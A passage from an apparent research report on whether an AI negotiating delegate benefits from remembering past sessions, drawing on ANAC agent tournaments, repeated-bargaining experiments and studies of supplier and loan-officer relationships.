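| 88 per seal, week 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The firm's copy opens with 84 in week 3, which is worth nothing to the supplier. The supplier's copy answers with its own first choice, 88 in week 1. Because this offer is new, the firm's copy moves one step down its list and proposes 84 in week 1. The supplier's copy was about to propose the same contract, so it accepts. Neither copy was told that the supplier cared most about the delivery week, yet they reached the contract with the highest total. Two copies of MiCRO always reach a deal that can't be improved for one side without making it worse for the other.

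### What the files were worth

In Renting's rerun of the tournament, the 11 learning programs averaged an individual utility of 0.666, and the other 8 averaged 0.623. Renting concludes that the learners clearly did better. The top four programs were all learners, but the difference in averages is weaker evidence than it appears. Scores ranged from 0.551 to 0.739 among the learners and from 0.577 to 0.707 among the rest. If the two groups had the same true average, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time (Welch's t-test, counting each program as one observation).

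The gap also depends on the repair of one program, LuckyAgent2022. *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023) reports official means of 0.622 and 0.610, a difference of only 0.012. In those results, a bug in LuckyAgent2022's learning mechanism left it last, with 0.301. After its designers fixed the bug, it came second in Renting's rerun, with 0.724.

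The learners scored higher, but social welfare was lower in their sessions, at 1.26 against 1.35 for the non-learners. Their opponents averaged 0.591, while the non-learners' opponents averaged 0.726. The learners also reached agreement less often, in 79% of their sessions against 85%. As a group, they bargained harder, but a comparison between different programs can't show whether memory was the cause or whether the people who used the files also happened to write tougher programs.

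A better test compares each program with itself. Renting ran the tournament again and emptied every program's directory after every session, so that each program always behaved as if it had never met its opponent. The learning programs ranked as follows among all 19:

| Learning program | Rank with files | Rank without files |
|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 1 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 2 | 4 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3 | 17 |
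| SuperAgent | 4 | 2 |
| CompromisingAgent | 6 | 6 |
| LearningAgent | 7 | 18 |
| AgentFO2 | 9 | 5 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 11 | 9 |
| PinarAgent | 12 | 13 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 17 | 19 |
| SmartAgent | 19 | 8 |

Five of the eleven programs ranked higher with their files, four ranked lower and two did not change rank. ChargingBoul came first with or without its files, so its success came more from its default way of bargaining than from the two numbers it stored. SmartAgent fell from the middle of the field to last place when it had access to its files.

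The learners' mean rank was 8.3 with files and 9.3 without, compared with 12.4 and 11.0 for the non-learners. So roughly two-fifths of the learners' lead remained when no program had saved information from earlier sessions. That part must come from how the programs bargain within a session.

DreamTeam109Agent's design could explain its fall from 3rd to 17th, which makes the fall weaker evidence for the value of memory. The program starts out demanding and uses its records to decide when to relax, so without them it never relaxes. Tjaronchery10Agent has the same problem, because it takes a hard line in its first session and, without memory, treats every session as its first. More generally, Renting notes that some programs may have become dependent on their learning mechanism. A designer who knew that the program would start fresh each time would have given it more moderate opening demands.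 The rerun therefore measures the harm of removing memory from a program built to need it, which is probably larger than the benefit of adding memory to a program built to work without it.

With access to its saved files, DreamTeam109Agent did best where a deal was hardest to reach. It ranked first in the one-third of scenarios where the two sides' interests clashed most, and seventh in the one-third where they clashed least. Across all the programs, 32% of sessions in the first group and 7% in the second ended without a deal. DreamTeam109Agent's rankings fit its method, since it uses its records largely to avoid that outcome.

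Using the same records also rewards stubborn opponents. SmartAgent had the lowest overall score of the 19 programs, yet it averaged 0.921 against DreamTeam109Agent, which got 0.445 in return. Conceding was reasonable for DreamTeam109Agent, since only one program scored above 0.445 against SmartAgent, and MiCRO, which doesn't lower its demands over repeated sessions, got 0.206. But a supplier that noticed a buyer lowering its demands after every bad session would have good reason to cause more of them.

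Renting wiped the files of all 19 programs at once, which is the experiment's main weakness for a firm considering resetting its own delegate, because the supplier would still have its files after such a reset. The simultaneous wipe removed both each program's information about its opponents and its reputation with them. Measuring how much a one-sided reset hurts a firm would require wiping one program at a time while the others kept their files, and Renting doesn't report such a run.

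The non-learning programs' results hint that the other side's memory matters. MiCRO behaved the same way in both runs, but it came 14th when no program had files and 10th when its opponents did. Most other non-learners ranked lower when their opponents had files. A program's rank can change just because other programs do better or worse, but Renting notes that the non-learners' utilities changed too, as opponents with files got better at reaching agreement with them.

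The league also left out most of what makes up relationship capital. The schedule made each pair meet 50 times, however badly the last session had gone, so no program could leave a bad partner or give a good one more business. An offer covered only the current deal, so programs could not promise a later favour. The deal was done once two programs agreed, so neither could pay early as the firm did, or pay late, or ship low-grade rubber. The 2022 results therefore show the effect of counterpart models, mixed with that of reputation.

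Renting also checked whether 50 sessions were enough by running 1,000 rounds, or 342,000 sessions. Scores changed most before round 400. After that they were fairly stable, though small changes still altered the ranking. The non-learners' scores were steadier. AgentFO2, which classifies its opponents and sets its minimum demand from their past behaviour, got noticeably worse as the rounds went on, so more experience didn't always help. A firm with four sessions a year would need over twelve years to reach 50 with one supplier and a century to reach 400. A delegate that learns from a single supplier would have to be useful after far fewer sessions than these programs had.

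### Which program a firm would choose

A program's average score against all opponents is a practical guide for a firm only if the firm is equally likely to meet any of them. Renting tested how much this matters by ranking the programs within each of the 524,268 groups of two or more that the 19 could form. Each of the 19 came first in at least one group. The mix of opponents will also change, because firms that have seen the results are unlikely to keep using the worst programs.

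Renting therefore treated the choice of program as a game in its own right. Two principals each pick one of the 19 programs to negotiate for them. Let $U_{A,B}$ be the average individual utility of program $A$ against program $B$. Two principals who both use $B$ are in equilibrium if

$$U_{B,B} \ge U_{A,B} \quad \text{for every program } A.$$

Each average comes from 2,500 sessions, and the learning programs kept their files. The scores of four programs illustrate the reasoning. Each row gives the scores of the program on the left against those at the top.

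| | ChargingBoul | SuperAgent | DreamTeam109Agent | MiCRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.705 | 0.764 |
| SuperAgent | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.802 | 0.607 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.797 | 0.744 | 0.743 | 0.623 |
| MiCRO | 0.822 | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.820 |

Suppose every principal starts with ChargingBoul, the tournament's best program. A principal that switches to MiCRO raises its score from 0.809 to 0.822. If all the others switch too, each scores 0.820, and none gains by changing programs again, because the best alternative against MiCRO is ChargingBoul, which scores 0.764. If every principal uses SuperAgent, each scores 0.767, and the best alternative is DreamTeam109Agent, which scores 0.744. These are the only two equilibria in which each principal uses a single program. In another 21 equilibria, principals choose at random between programs, but all of these give lower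 scores. In the best of them, each principal uses SuperAgent 66% of the time and MiCRO 34%, for an expected score of 0.712.

So the highest-scoring equilibrium uses MiCRO, the program with no memory, although it finished only 10th in the tournament with 0.640. MiCRO does well against opponents that concede in small steps and badly against some of the weaker programs. When it played ProcrastinAgent, MiCRO averaged 0.104 and ProcrastinAgent 0.085, so most of their sessions must have ended without a deal. Those failures count as much as any other result in the tournament, but they don't affect the equilibrium scores because nobody picks ProcrastinAgent in equilibrium.

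Renting suggests that learning is most useful against weak opponents, and the full scores fit this. The learners averaged 0.952 against AgentFish, the most generous program in the field, while the other non-learners averaged 0.847. Against MiCRO, the learners averaged only 0.484 and the other non-learners 0.564. Part of this difference again reflects how hard the learners bargain rather than their memory. But the pattern agrees with the pricing example, where a seller gained from remembering only if most buyers failed to look ahead.

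The equilibrium result assumes that principals know all the scores and can choose only among these 19 programs, and a new program could upset both equilibria. The analysis also doesn't rule memory out, since SuperAgent uses files. The scenarios may suit MiCRO, because in about a third of them two copies of it would reach exactly the deal with the highest total. Nobody knows how often real contracts have that property. However, Renting found that the other programs also did better in the scenarios that have it, and that the tournament ranking hardly changed between kinds of scenario.

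### The leagues since 2022

In 2023, the ANL again let programs store files freely and negotiate in 50 random scenarios against each opponent. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023) barred programs from saving anything between negotiations, in working memory or on disk, although they would meet the same opponents several times. The 2024 task was to infer an opponent's reservation value within one session, given the rest of its preferences. In its answers to entrants' questions for 2025, the ANL threatened to disqualify any program that passed data from one negotiation to another.

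In the 2025 competition, however, a negotiation was a series of deals. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that bargained with several opponents in turn and was scored on the combination of deals. In one scenario it was a buyer that wanted ten units in total from several sellers. It had to remember how many it had already bought, which is a different skill from remembering how a particular seller behaves. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, the 2026 challenge rewarded programs for misleading their opponent as well as for the deal they got. A program that has to hide its preferences from an observant opponent faces part of the supplier's problem in the pump-seal purchase, but within a single negotiation.

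ANAC's supply-chain league comes closer to a continuing business relationship. Each program manages a factory and negotiates repeatedly with the same partners over many simulated days to buy inputs or sell outputs. In the simpler of the two main tracks, goods perish overnight, so no stock carries over. Aydoğan and colleagues point out in their account of 2025 that one day therefore affects another only by changing how partners negotiate later. This makes the track a good place to study memory between deals.

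The harder track also has something like a public reputation. Under the 2022 rules, a factory that couldn't deliver or pay as agreed received a penalty, and the simulator added its name to a breach list. If other factories consult the list, they can avoid an unreliable partner without keeping their own notes.

Even so, the winners of both tracks of this league in 2024 and 2025 relied mainly on rules of thumb suited to the market rather than elaborate models of individual partners. The 2025 winner of the harder track based its minimum prices on its expected production and storage costs. One of the top programs in the simpler track aimed to share the gains fairly and reach agreement quickly. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that controlling costs often works better than complex opponent modelling in volatile markets where a factory negotiates with many partners at once. A factory in such a market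 can make up for a bad deal by trading with another partner on the same day, so knowing any single partner well is worth less to it than to a firm with one main supplier. The organisers haven't published a comparison of the same factory programs with and without their memory of earlier days.

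## Experiments in which people bargain more than once

A sales manager who felt cheated in spring may bargain differently in summer, even if neither the seals nor their cost has changed. The leagues between programs could not show this. Psychologists and economists study it by having people bargain two or more times, often comparing pairs who stay together with people who get a new partner. A firm that replaces its delegate falls between these two cases, because the supplier meets a new negotiator but still faces the same firm. To apply these experiments, the firm therefore has to ask whether an effect depended on the same person returning or only on someone knowing what had happened.

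### Measuring how a deal felt

*Subjective value* is how a negotiator feels about the outcome, the process, themselves and the relationship. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, began by asking 103 people what they had cared about in their recent negotiations, at work and in private life. Of these, 43 were students, 32 had answered notices around Boston and 28 were negotiation practitioners. Their answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation theorists sorted into four groups.

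This work produced the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire with 16 questions in four groups. Elfenbein, one of its designers, explains what each group covers. After a deal on pump seals, the supplier's sales manager would say whether 88 seemed a good and legitimate price, whether they had lost face or felt competent, whether the buyer had listened and been fair, and whether the two had built enough trust to work together again. In a course version, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu's *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)* (2005), people answer each question with a number from 1 to 5, and those whose talks failed answer as many questions as they can.

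These scores can fall when the financial result improves. Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who aimed higher got better deals but were less satisfied with them. Negotiators also seldom find out how well they did. The firm that pays 88 never learns that the supplier would have accepted 82, so a human buyer has to go by impressions, which then guide what the buyer does next time. When the researchers tested the questionnaire, its scores predicted people's later negotiation decisions better than their economic results did.

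Curhan and colleagues suggest several ways in which feeling good about one deal could help a negotiator earn more in later ones. The negotiator may try harder next time, and a counterpart who also felt good may give the negotiator a better reputation. Two people who got on may also tell each other more about what they want, which helps them find trades. A program negotiating for the firm may have no feelings that would make it try harder, but the supplier's sales manager can still speak well of the firm and be open with whatever delegate it sends.

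### Good feelings and the second deal

Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, tested the link between feelings and money with two rounds of negotiation. People who reported higher subjective value after round 1 achieved better individual and joint results in round 2, even when the researchers controlled for earnings in round 1. Subjective value, but not economic results, also predicted who wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again.

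The researchers measured these feelings rather than assigning them, so the results could have other explanations. Suppose two pairs each earn 20,000 in round 1, but one communicates easily and enjoys the session while the other finds it a struggle. In round 2, the pair that communicates easily finds a better deal and earns 23,000, while the other earns 20,000 again. Feelings then predict round 2 earnings even when round 1 earnings are held constant, but making the unhappy pair feel better wouldn't have increased its earnings.

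In *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations*, Becker and Curhan (2018) found that people who felt better after one negotiation did worse in the next when they faced a different counterpart. This was true of both students in a laboratory and employees who negotiated as part of their jobs. The finding is evidence against the idea that skilled negotiators simply enjoy negotiating and earn more whoever they meet. If that were the whole explanation, people who felt good after one deal would also do well against someone new.

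The employees bargained with fuel suppliers for a US transport company. The students played a buyer or seller four times in a row, with a new counterpart each time, according to MIT Sloan's *Why Trump’s pride in his negotiating ability may be backfiring* (2017). Pride accounted for the drop in the field study, but in the laboratory it explained the drop only for men. Anger did not explain the drop in either study. MIT News' *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction* reports that the pattern disappeared overnight among the fuel buyers, so a night's rest seems to have been enough to remove it.

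Becker and Curhan describe earlier research as showing a positive link when the same two people negotiate repeatedly. Together with their own result, this suggests that the benefit is specific to the pair and doesn't carry over when a negotiator deals with someone else. It doesn't show whether the first round created the benefit or the pair suited each other from the start. In a stronger test, researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the counterparts to listen carefully and acknowledge good offers, then compare the two groups' second deals.

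*People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* (Townsend, Kray and Delecourt, 2026) reports five studies of more than 2,000 people. Participants liked women more as negotiating partners and were keener to negotiate with them again, even when they didn't know the partner's gender. Women and men earned about the same. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Relationship Building in Negotiation*, chat transcripts suggested that women more often accepted offers explicitly and acknowledged the other side's point of view.

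A firm could put that behaviour into a delegate's instructions, and each quarter's new copy would probably treat the supplier in the same style without any memory of earlier sessions. But Townsend and colleagues compared women with men and didn't assign the wording, so they can't show that the wording alone made people want to return. A delegate told to praise every offer might also sound insincere by the third quarter.

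Some of the gain from repetition comes from practice. In *The influence of experience on negotiation performance*, Thompson separated experience with a bargaining task from experience with a particular opponent. Practice taught people to make trades in which each side gives way on what it cares about less, and they could use this skill in different negotiations. They were much less able to transfer the skill of noticing where both sides wanted the same thing. Familiarity with the opponent did not affect performance. A firm can give a reset delegate this kind of practice through training or instructions, without keeping a file on any supplier.

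### When one side remembers losing

Shared history can also prevent a deal. Camerer and Loewenstein (1993) had pairs negotiate the sale of an item, and every pair reached an agreement. The researchers then told each side the other's reservation value and had the same pairs negotiate the same sale again. This time a significant share failed to agree. In the researchers' explanation, people who had gained less the first time wanted to make up for it, while those who had gained more thought the first deal was irrelevant. But people in the second round also knew their counterpart's limit, which could have changed their demands for other reasons.

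Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations*, removed that complication by assigning the history. Pairs in Budapest took a trivia quiz, and each correct answer added 90 forints, about \$0.45 at the time, to a joint pot. Some pairs, chosen at random, split the pot equally, while in the others the person with more correct answers took all of it. Two-fifths of the questions were so hard that winning was largely luck, and nobody learned how many questions they had answered correctly.

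Each pair then took another quiz and had to divide a new pot. Both people wrote down how much they wanted. If the demands came to more than the pot, the pair tried once more. If they failed again, the pot shrank by 20% and the rest was divided between them at random. Suppose a pair has 1,080 forints to divide. Someone who got nothing the first time might ask for 700 as compensation, while the earlier winner asks for an equal half, 540. Together they want 1,240. If neither gives way, they lose 216 forints and the rest is split at random.

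*Conflicting Histories Harm Negotiations, Researchers Say* (Rea, 2015) reports that pairs with the unequal history failed about three times as often as pairs with the equal one. The factor of three is imprecise because only 39 pairs had the equal history and about as many had the unequal one. In a second experiment, everyone had an unequal history, but some of the losers faced a winner from a different pair. These pairs of strangers failed less often than pairs who had bargained together before. The losers sought compensation only from the person who had won at their expense.

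This effect occurred only when the same two parties met, and it did not depend on misconduct. The researchers had set the division, so it revealed neither greed in the winner nor anything useful about the winner's tactics. But each winner both negotiated and kept the money, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a firm changes its delegate. The firm would still have last year's gain, and the supplier might well ask the new delegate for compensation.

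Say the firm got the seals for 83 last year because the supplier badly needed cash. This year the sales manager asks for 93 to even things out. A reset delegate sees only an unexplained increase of 10. A delegate with the firm's file can recognise the claim and consider a compromise, such as a slightly higher price or faster payment. But the file might not be enough, since the winners in Budapest knew exactly what had happened and still often refused to compensate the losers.

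Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015) found in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* that an earlier profitable or unprofitable exchange changed people's feelings, motives and opening positions in a complex negotiation over several issues. A delegate that knows about the earlier exchange is more likely to understand why the other side's opening offer is unusually generous or harsh.

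### Failed talks, tough reputations and lies

O'Connor and Arnold (2001), in *Distributive spirals*, compared how people reacted to failed negotiations and to agreements in three studies. People whose negotiations had failed thought worse of their counterpart and planned to share less information in future. How strongly they reacted depended on how confident they were in their ability to handle disputes.

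O'Connor, Arnold and Burris (2005) studied people across consecutive negotiations in *Negotiators' Bargaining Histories and Their Effects on Future Negotiation Performance*. Those who had failed to agree in the first negotiation were more likely to fail again or to reach a deal with a low total value in the next. This held even when they changed partners, so at least part of the effect did not depend on facing the same person. But a stubborn person would also fail both times, so the result shows carry-over only to the extent that the first failure was caused by something other than the negotiator's own traits.

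This is a point in favour of a reset. If a negotiator brings the effects of a failure to an unrelated deal, replacing that negotiator should remove those effects from the firm's side, though the supplier's sales manager would still bring their own. The firm might also want the next delegate to know which terms caused the breakdown without reading their predecessor's bitter account of it.

A reputation can affect a negotiation even when the two sides have no shared past. In the email experiment by Tinsley and colleagues, novices became more guarded when warned that their counterpart was a distributive expert, and experts with this reputation got worse deals than experts without it. The researchers supplied the reputation themselves, so the effect did not depend on a previous meeting or on the expert's memory.

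Unlike the negotiators who got these worse deals, the buyer in the carpet example gained from seeming stubborn, probably because the buyer and seller had only a fixed sum to divide. In a deal with several issues, each side needs to know what the other cares about. Hart and Schweitzer, in *Getting to less*, cite research in which a reputation for strictness improved a negotiator's terms. The firm could therefore gain from such a reputation when it is negotiating only the price of seals, but lose from it when it is also negotiating delivery dates and warranties.

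Lies give the other side a more specific reason to retaliate. Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) studied this in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets any of the sum. Anonymous pairs played four games and could send each other messages. Each side had some private information about its resources or alternatives, and the researchers later revealed some of it.

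In one experiment, proposers could lie about how much money they had to divide. A proposer with 20 could claim to have only 10 and offer 5, which looked like an equal split until the responder learned the real amount. Responders rejected later offers from exposed liars more often than similar offers from honest proposers or from liars whose lies had stayed secret, even though they gave up money by doing so. Exposure had little effect on how the liars themselves behaved afterward.

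Victims retaliated only if they knew about the lie. It is less clear whether they would have punished a replacement negotiator, since the liar in these games kept the profits. If the supplier finds out that the firm's last delegate invented a rival quote of 84, the next delegate should know about it. Otherwise, the new delegate may mention a real quote and not understand why the supplier ignores it.

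### What happens after the signature

Most negotiation experiments end when people reach a deal, but Hart and Schweitzer studied the work that followed. In six studies, they compared the performance of people who negotiated their wage with that of people who received a fixed offer. Negotiating could lower performance, both in tasks that needed effort and in creative writing. This could happen even when the two sides met face to face or had room for a deal that benefited both. People who had negotiated saw more conflict with their employer, and this perception accounted for the link between negotiating and poorer work.

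These experiments compare negotiating with not negotiating, so they don't measure the value of memory. But they show how a firm could learn the wrong lesson from its records. Suppose hard bargaining cuts the price of seals from 96 to 88 and saves the firm 8,000. If the supplier's workers then take less care and each failed seal costs 200 in repairs, 40 extra failures cancel the saving. A delegate whose notes contain only prices would record the session as a success and bargain just as hard next quarter.

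The effect should be smaller for seals than for a service, because the sales manager negotiates the price while factory workers who never met the buyer make the seals. A house painter does both the haggling and the painting. Hart and Schweitzer also expected that negotiating could sometimes improve motivation, because it gives people more say over their terms. For any of this to be useful later, someone has to connect the quality of the work with how the parties reached the deal. The firm's maintenance department is more likely than its delegate to have the figures needed to do this.

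Hart and Schweitzer also review studies in which a display of anger during a negotiation reduced trust, lowered profit in a subsequent negotiation and made counterparts more likely to abandon an accepted deal for a better one. A later delegate would get some warning of such a reaction from a transcript, but not from the signed contract.

### Making promises about an uncertain future

Negotiators who expect to meet again can also make trades that span more than one deal. The firm could accept late delivery this quarter in return for priority next quarter. Mannix, Tinsley and Bazerman (1995), in *Negotiating over Time*, studied what prevents beneficial agreements of this kind. Curhan and colleagues cite that work to support the idea that rapport from one negotiation encourages the openness needed in the next. Somebody has to remember such a trade when the firm's turn comes, but that could be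 the purchasing office.

Informal promises are harder to carry over when circumstances change. Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021), in *Building an Equilibrium*, had fixed pairs of buyers and sellers trade repeatedly. The game ended after a random number of rounds, so no pair could plan around a known last round. Everyone knew the conditions would change after a few rounds, but not how. Before trading, each pair could discuss how to play the whole game and write down a non-binding agreement.

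Some pairs wrote a narrow rule and others wrote a broad principle. For pump seals, a rule might be 1,000 seals at 88 each, while a principle might be to share any change in costs equally. If more expensive rubber adds 10 per seal to the supplier's costs, the pair can use the principle to work out a new price of 93, but the rule doesn't cover the change.

Shortly before changing the conditions, the researchers paused the game and described several possible changes. For each one, they asked both people in a pair what their agreement required and what they expected the parties to do. They then made one of the changes and let the pairs continue. Pairs that had agreed on a principle earned more afterwards. They were no more likely than other pairs to interpret their agreement the same way, but they were more willing to do what they thought it required, so they more often did what the other side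 expected.

Pairs had chosen their own type of agreement, so the better pairs might simply have preferred principles. To test this, Gibbons and colleagues encouraged another group to write principles. More pairs wrote them, and more pairs settled on the most efficient quality right after the change. But some buyers paid less than their sellers expected, and the resulting conflicts prevented any lasting improvement in profit.

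A short file may not tell a new delegate what an agreement means in practice. The encouraged pairs had principles on paper, but many lacked a common understanding of the price. A promise to treat each other fairly could mean 88 to the buyer and 98 to the seller. If the firm keeps only the sentence both sides signed, it loses the discussion that might have settled the meaning. Everyone in this experiment kept the same partner, so it doesn't show how well a newcomer would do after reading the full discussion. Still, the firm has reason to save examples of how the parties applied their promise, such as when they split a rise in shipping costs.

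### Software that bargains with the same person again

In 2017, ANAC added a Human-Agent League, in which programs negotiate with people. The two sides exchange offers, ready-made messages, statements about their preferences and emotional expressions on a web page. In the second league, each person negotiated with the same program several times in a row, so a program could do the person a favour in one session and have it repaid in a later one. Such favours had no place in the 2022 league between programs.

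To see how a favour creates value, suppose a program and a person have to decide who gets one item today and another tomorrow. Today's item is worth 10 to the program and 4 to the person, and tomorrow's is worth 4 to the program and 10 to the person. If they toss a coin each day, each earns 7 in total on average. If the person lets the program have today's item and the program returns the favour tomorrow, each earns 10.

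The extra value appears only over the two days together, because on either day alone, no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off, whoever got the item. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2015) call this Pareto efficiency over time in *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations*. They built a program that asked people for favours early in a series of negotiations. People who faced it were more likely to find the deals that were best over the whole series.

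Asking people for a favour led them to find more joint value later, whether or not the program repaid it. The programs that repaid favours earned the most for themselves. In the two-day example, a program that takes today's item and then insists on a coin toss tomorrow gets 12 on average, 2 more than if it repays the favour. The person gets only 5 on average and has little reason to do the program another favour.

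If a program owes a person tomorrow's item, one line in a record kept by the program's principal is enough to remind it. If nobody passes that line on, a program whose memory has been reset will break the promise without knowing it, and the person can't tell this from cheating. Calling in a favour requires both sides to have a record of it. A firm that tells its supplier "you owe us one" won't get the favour returned if the supplier's new sales manager has never heard of the debt.

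*The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports on the second league. People generally liked a program less when it did better at their expense, but a program could win and remain popular if the negotiation's potential for mutual gain went undiscovered. The most successful program took advantage of this by exchanging favours across negotiations, so it could take more in one session and offer something back in another.

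One possible reason is that people don't resent missing a deal they never knew about. That would fit Camerer and Loewenstein's experiment, in which pairs began failing to agree only after learning each other's limits. If so, a delegate could lose some of its popularity when the counterpart keeps good records. A supplier that reviews a year of contracts might discover that the firm had steered it away from a better arrangement, and think less of the deals it had been happy to sign.

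The league compared programs from different teams, which differed in much more than how they used favours. Mell and colleagues call their results exploratory. A clearer test would run the winning program twice, once with its record of earlier sessions and once without, while people still remembered what it had promised. Another useful test would have a second program take over halfway with the first one's record. If people honoured the favours they owed the first program, the benefit would not depend on the same negotiator returning.

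People also carry what they learn from negotiating with a program into dealings with others. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies of this. The researchers developed a questionnaire on how far people approve of manipulative tactics, and found that the answers depended on people's previous experience of negotiating, particularly bad experiences. In the third study, people approved of deception more after negotiating with programs designed to give them a certain kind of bad experience.

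That study assigned participants their experience, so it supports a causal claim better than a survey of past experience could. However, it measured approval of deceptive tactics, and people who approve of a tactic may not use it. The earlier studies also examined people who negotiate through an artificial representative. Mell and colleagues' results challenge previous research suggesting that such people lean towards fairness.

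The program changed the person's attitude, so the effect didn't depend on meeting the same program again. If the firm's delegate treats a new sales manager harshly this quarter, erasing the delegate's memory won't restore the manager's earlier view of what is acceptable.

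## Long business relationships and changes of negotiator

A firm may deal with one supplier for ten years and send several people to negotiate with it over that time, whereas laboratory pairs rarely bargain for more than a few hours. Data from these long relationships can show how much a buyer will pay to stay with a familiar supplier. They can also show what happens when the person who handled a relationship leaves, which is the closest human equivalent to resetting a delegate.

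### What a buyer will pay for a familiar supplier

Elfenbein and Zenger (2014), in *What is a relationship worth?*, estimated the value of familiarity from a large manufacturer's choices in online auctions. Suppliers competed for each parts contract by lowering their bids, but the manufacturer didn't have to accept the lowest one. Suppose an unfamiliar supplier bids 88 per pump seal, and the manufacturer instead pays 90 to an otherwise identical supplier it has used for years. The history is then worth at least 2 per seal to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer would turn the old supplier down at 93, the history is worth less than 5.

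Data from many such choices can be used to estimate how much more a buyer will pay a familiar bidder. In simplified form, the statistical model gives each bid a score of $-\alpha p + \beta h$, where $p$ is the price and $h$ measures past business with the bidder. A bid with a higher score is more likely to win. One more unit of history therefore offsets a price increase of $\beta/\alpha$, which is the premium the buyer is willing to pay for it.

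The manufacturer was willing to pay more to suppliers it had bought from before, even though the parts were close to commodities. The premium grew with the amount and duration of past business. It was also larger where more could go wrong, particularly when the supplier had to invest in something specific to the contract, such as a mould that fits only this firm's seals, because the buyer can't then quickly find another source if the supplier cuts corners.

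This doesn't prove that doing business together created the value. A manufacturer keeps the suppliers that perform well and drops the others, so a long history is partly a sign that the supplier was good from the start. The company inspected all bidders in advance and admitted only those able to make the parts, which reduces differences in ability, but a capable supplier can still choose to deliver late.

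The premium also combines two things that past deals can leave behind. If the firm pays 2 extra because ten years of invoices show that this supplier is punctual, it is paying for a counterpart model, which a new delegate could get from the same invoices. It is paying for relationship capital if the supplier tries harder for this firm because of those ten years. The firm's choices look the same in both cases, and they show only what it believed a familiar supplier was worth, which may be more than the firm received.

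Surveys have a similar problem. *Relational Contracts and Trust in a High-Tech Industry* finds that in the German car industry, more trust between buyer and supplier goes with higher-quality parts. Trust may improve the parts, but carmakers may also trust suppliers more because their parts are good.

### Who keeps the value

A supplier that knows the firm would pay 2 extra per seal has a reason to ask for it. Elfenbein and Zenger (2017) argue in *Creating and Capturing Value in Repeated Exchange Relationships* that this can make a buyer spread its orders among several suppliers, even though concentrating them would create more value.

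Suppose the firm will award two contracts, one after the other. It has completed two contracts with its old supplier and none with a newcomer that makes equally good seals. A supplier's next contract is worth an extra 3,000 to the firm after one completed contract, 5,000 after two and 6,000 after three.

If the firm chooses the old supplier now, that supplier's history will be worth 6,000 at the next award and the newcomer's will be worth nothing. The old supplier might then raise its price by almost 6,000. If the firm chooses the newcomer now, the old supplier's history will be worth 5,000 and the newcomer's 3,000. The old supplier can then add at most the 2,000 difference to its price, so the firm keeps at least 3,000. Switching therefore lowers the most the firm could gain next time from 6,000 to 5,000, but raises the least it could gain from almost nothing to 3,000.

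Let $\gamma$ be the share of the old supplier's advantage over the newcomer that it will manage to charge for. On the second contract, the firm gains $6{,}000(1-\gamma)$ if it stayed and $3{,}000 + 2{,}000(1-\gamma)$ if it switched, so considering that contract alone, switching is better when $\gamma$ is above 0.25. On the first contract, the old supplier's history is already worth 5,000. If the old supplier asks for a premium of 4,000 on that contract, the firm loses 1,000 there by switching, so it should switch only if it expects $\gamma$ to be above 0.5.

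Elfenbein and Zenger tested these ideas on 3,032 bids from 860 suppliers for 557 bundles of parts that one manufacturer put up for auction in 2005 and 2006. The median contract lasted three years. Suppliers that had done more business with the manufacturer asked for higher prices, but this premium was smaller when their rivals also had a history with it. Suppliers raised their premiums after winning and lowered them after losing, which is consistent with learning how much the buyer valued their history.

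The manufacturer's awards made the suppliers' histories more equal. The manufacturer also varied the weight it gave to history over time, which made its limit harder to guess. Elfenbein and Zenger interpret this as strategy, although disagreement among purchasing staff might have produced the same variation. They don't claim to have found the main reason buyers spread their orders.

A supplier may find a program easier to predict than a purchasing department. If a delegate always pays up to 2 extra for a familiar supplier, that supplier can find the limit by raising its price a little each year. The firm therefore gains less from a good record of the relationship if its delegate uses the record predictably.

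### When the loan officer leaves

Bank data can sometimes show whether the same person has to stay in charge of a relationship, which the auction data can't. *Do Relationships Matter?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2014) studies BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. Each client normally keeps one loan officer, who visits the business, judges how much the client can repay and often gives advice. A central department assigns a risk category from recorded data.

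When a loan officer leaves, the bank keeps the client's repayment history and risk category but may lose the officer's *soft information*, meaning knowledge that is hard to write down or verify, such as whether a shopkeeper who pays late is dishonest or just had a bad month. The replacement is in much the same position as a new delegate whose principal has kept an incomplete record.

Drexler and Schoar followed 187,000 clients and 480 loan officers from 2006 to 2008 and compared the same clients' results with and without their usual officer. In an average month, about 6% of clients got a new loan. When the officer was away, that figure fell by 1.18 percentage points, or about a fifth. The bank approved a smaller share of applications, and clients applied 13% less often. Clients who had been paying on time were about a fifth more likely to miss a payment. Interest rates and loan lengths did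 not change significantly.

The lower approval rate fits a loss of information, since a replacement who can't judge a client may refuse a sound loan. The other changes came from the clients, who still owed the same money to the same bank under the same contract. Drexler and Schoar see these changes as a loss of loyalty, though they did not measure the clients' subjective value. Part of the explanation could also be that officers visit clients who fall behind, and a replacement who takes on a second set of clients may make fewer visits.

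The reason for an officer's absence affected how much time and motivation the officer had to brief a replacement. The table shows the percentage-point change in a client's monthly chance of each result.

| Reason for absence | Officers | New loan from BancoEstado | New loan from another bank | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
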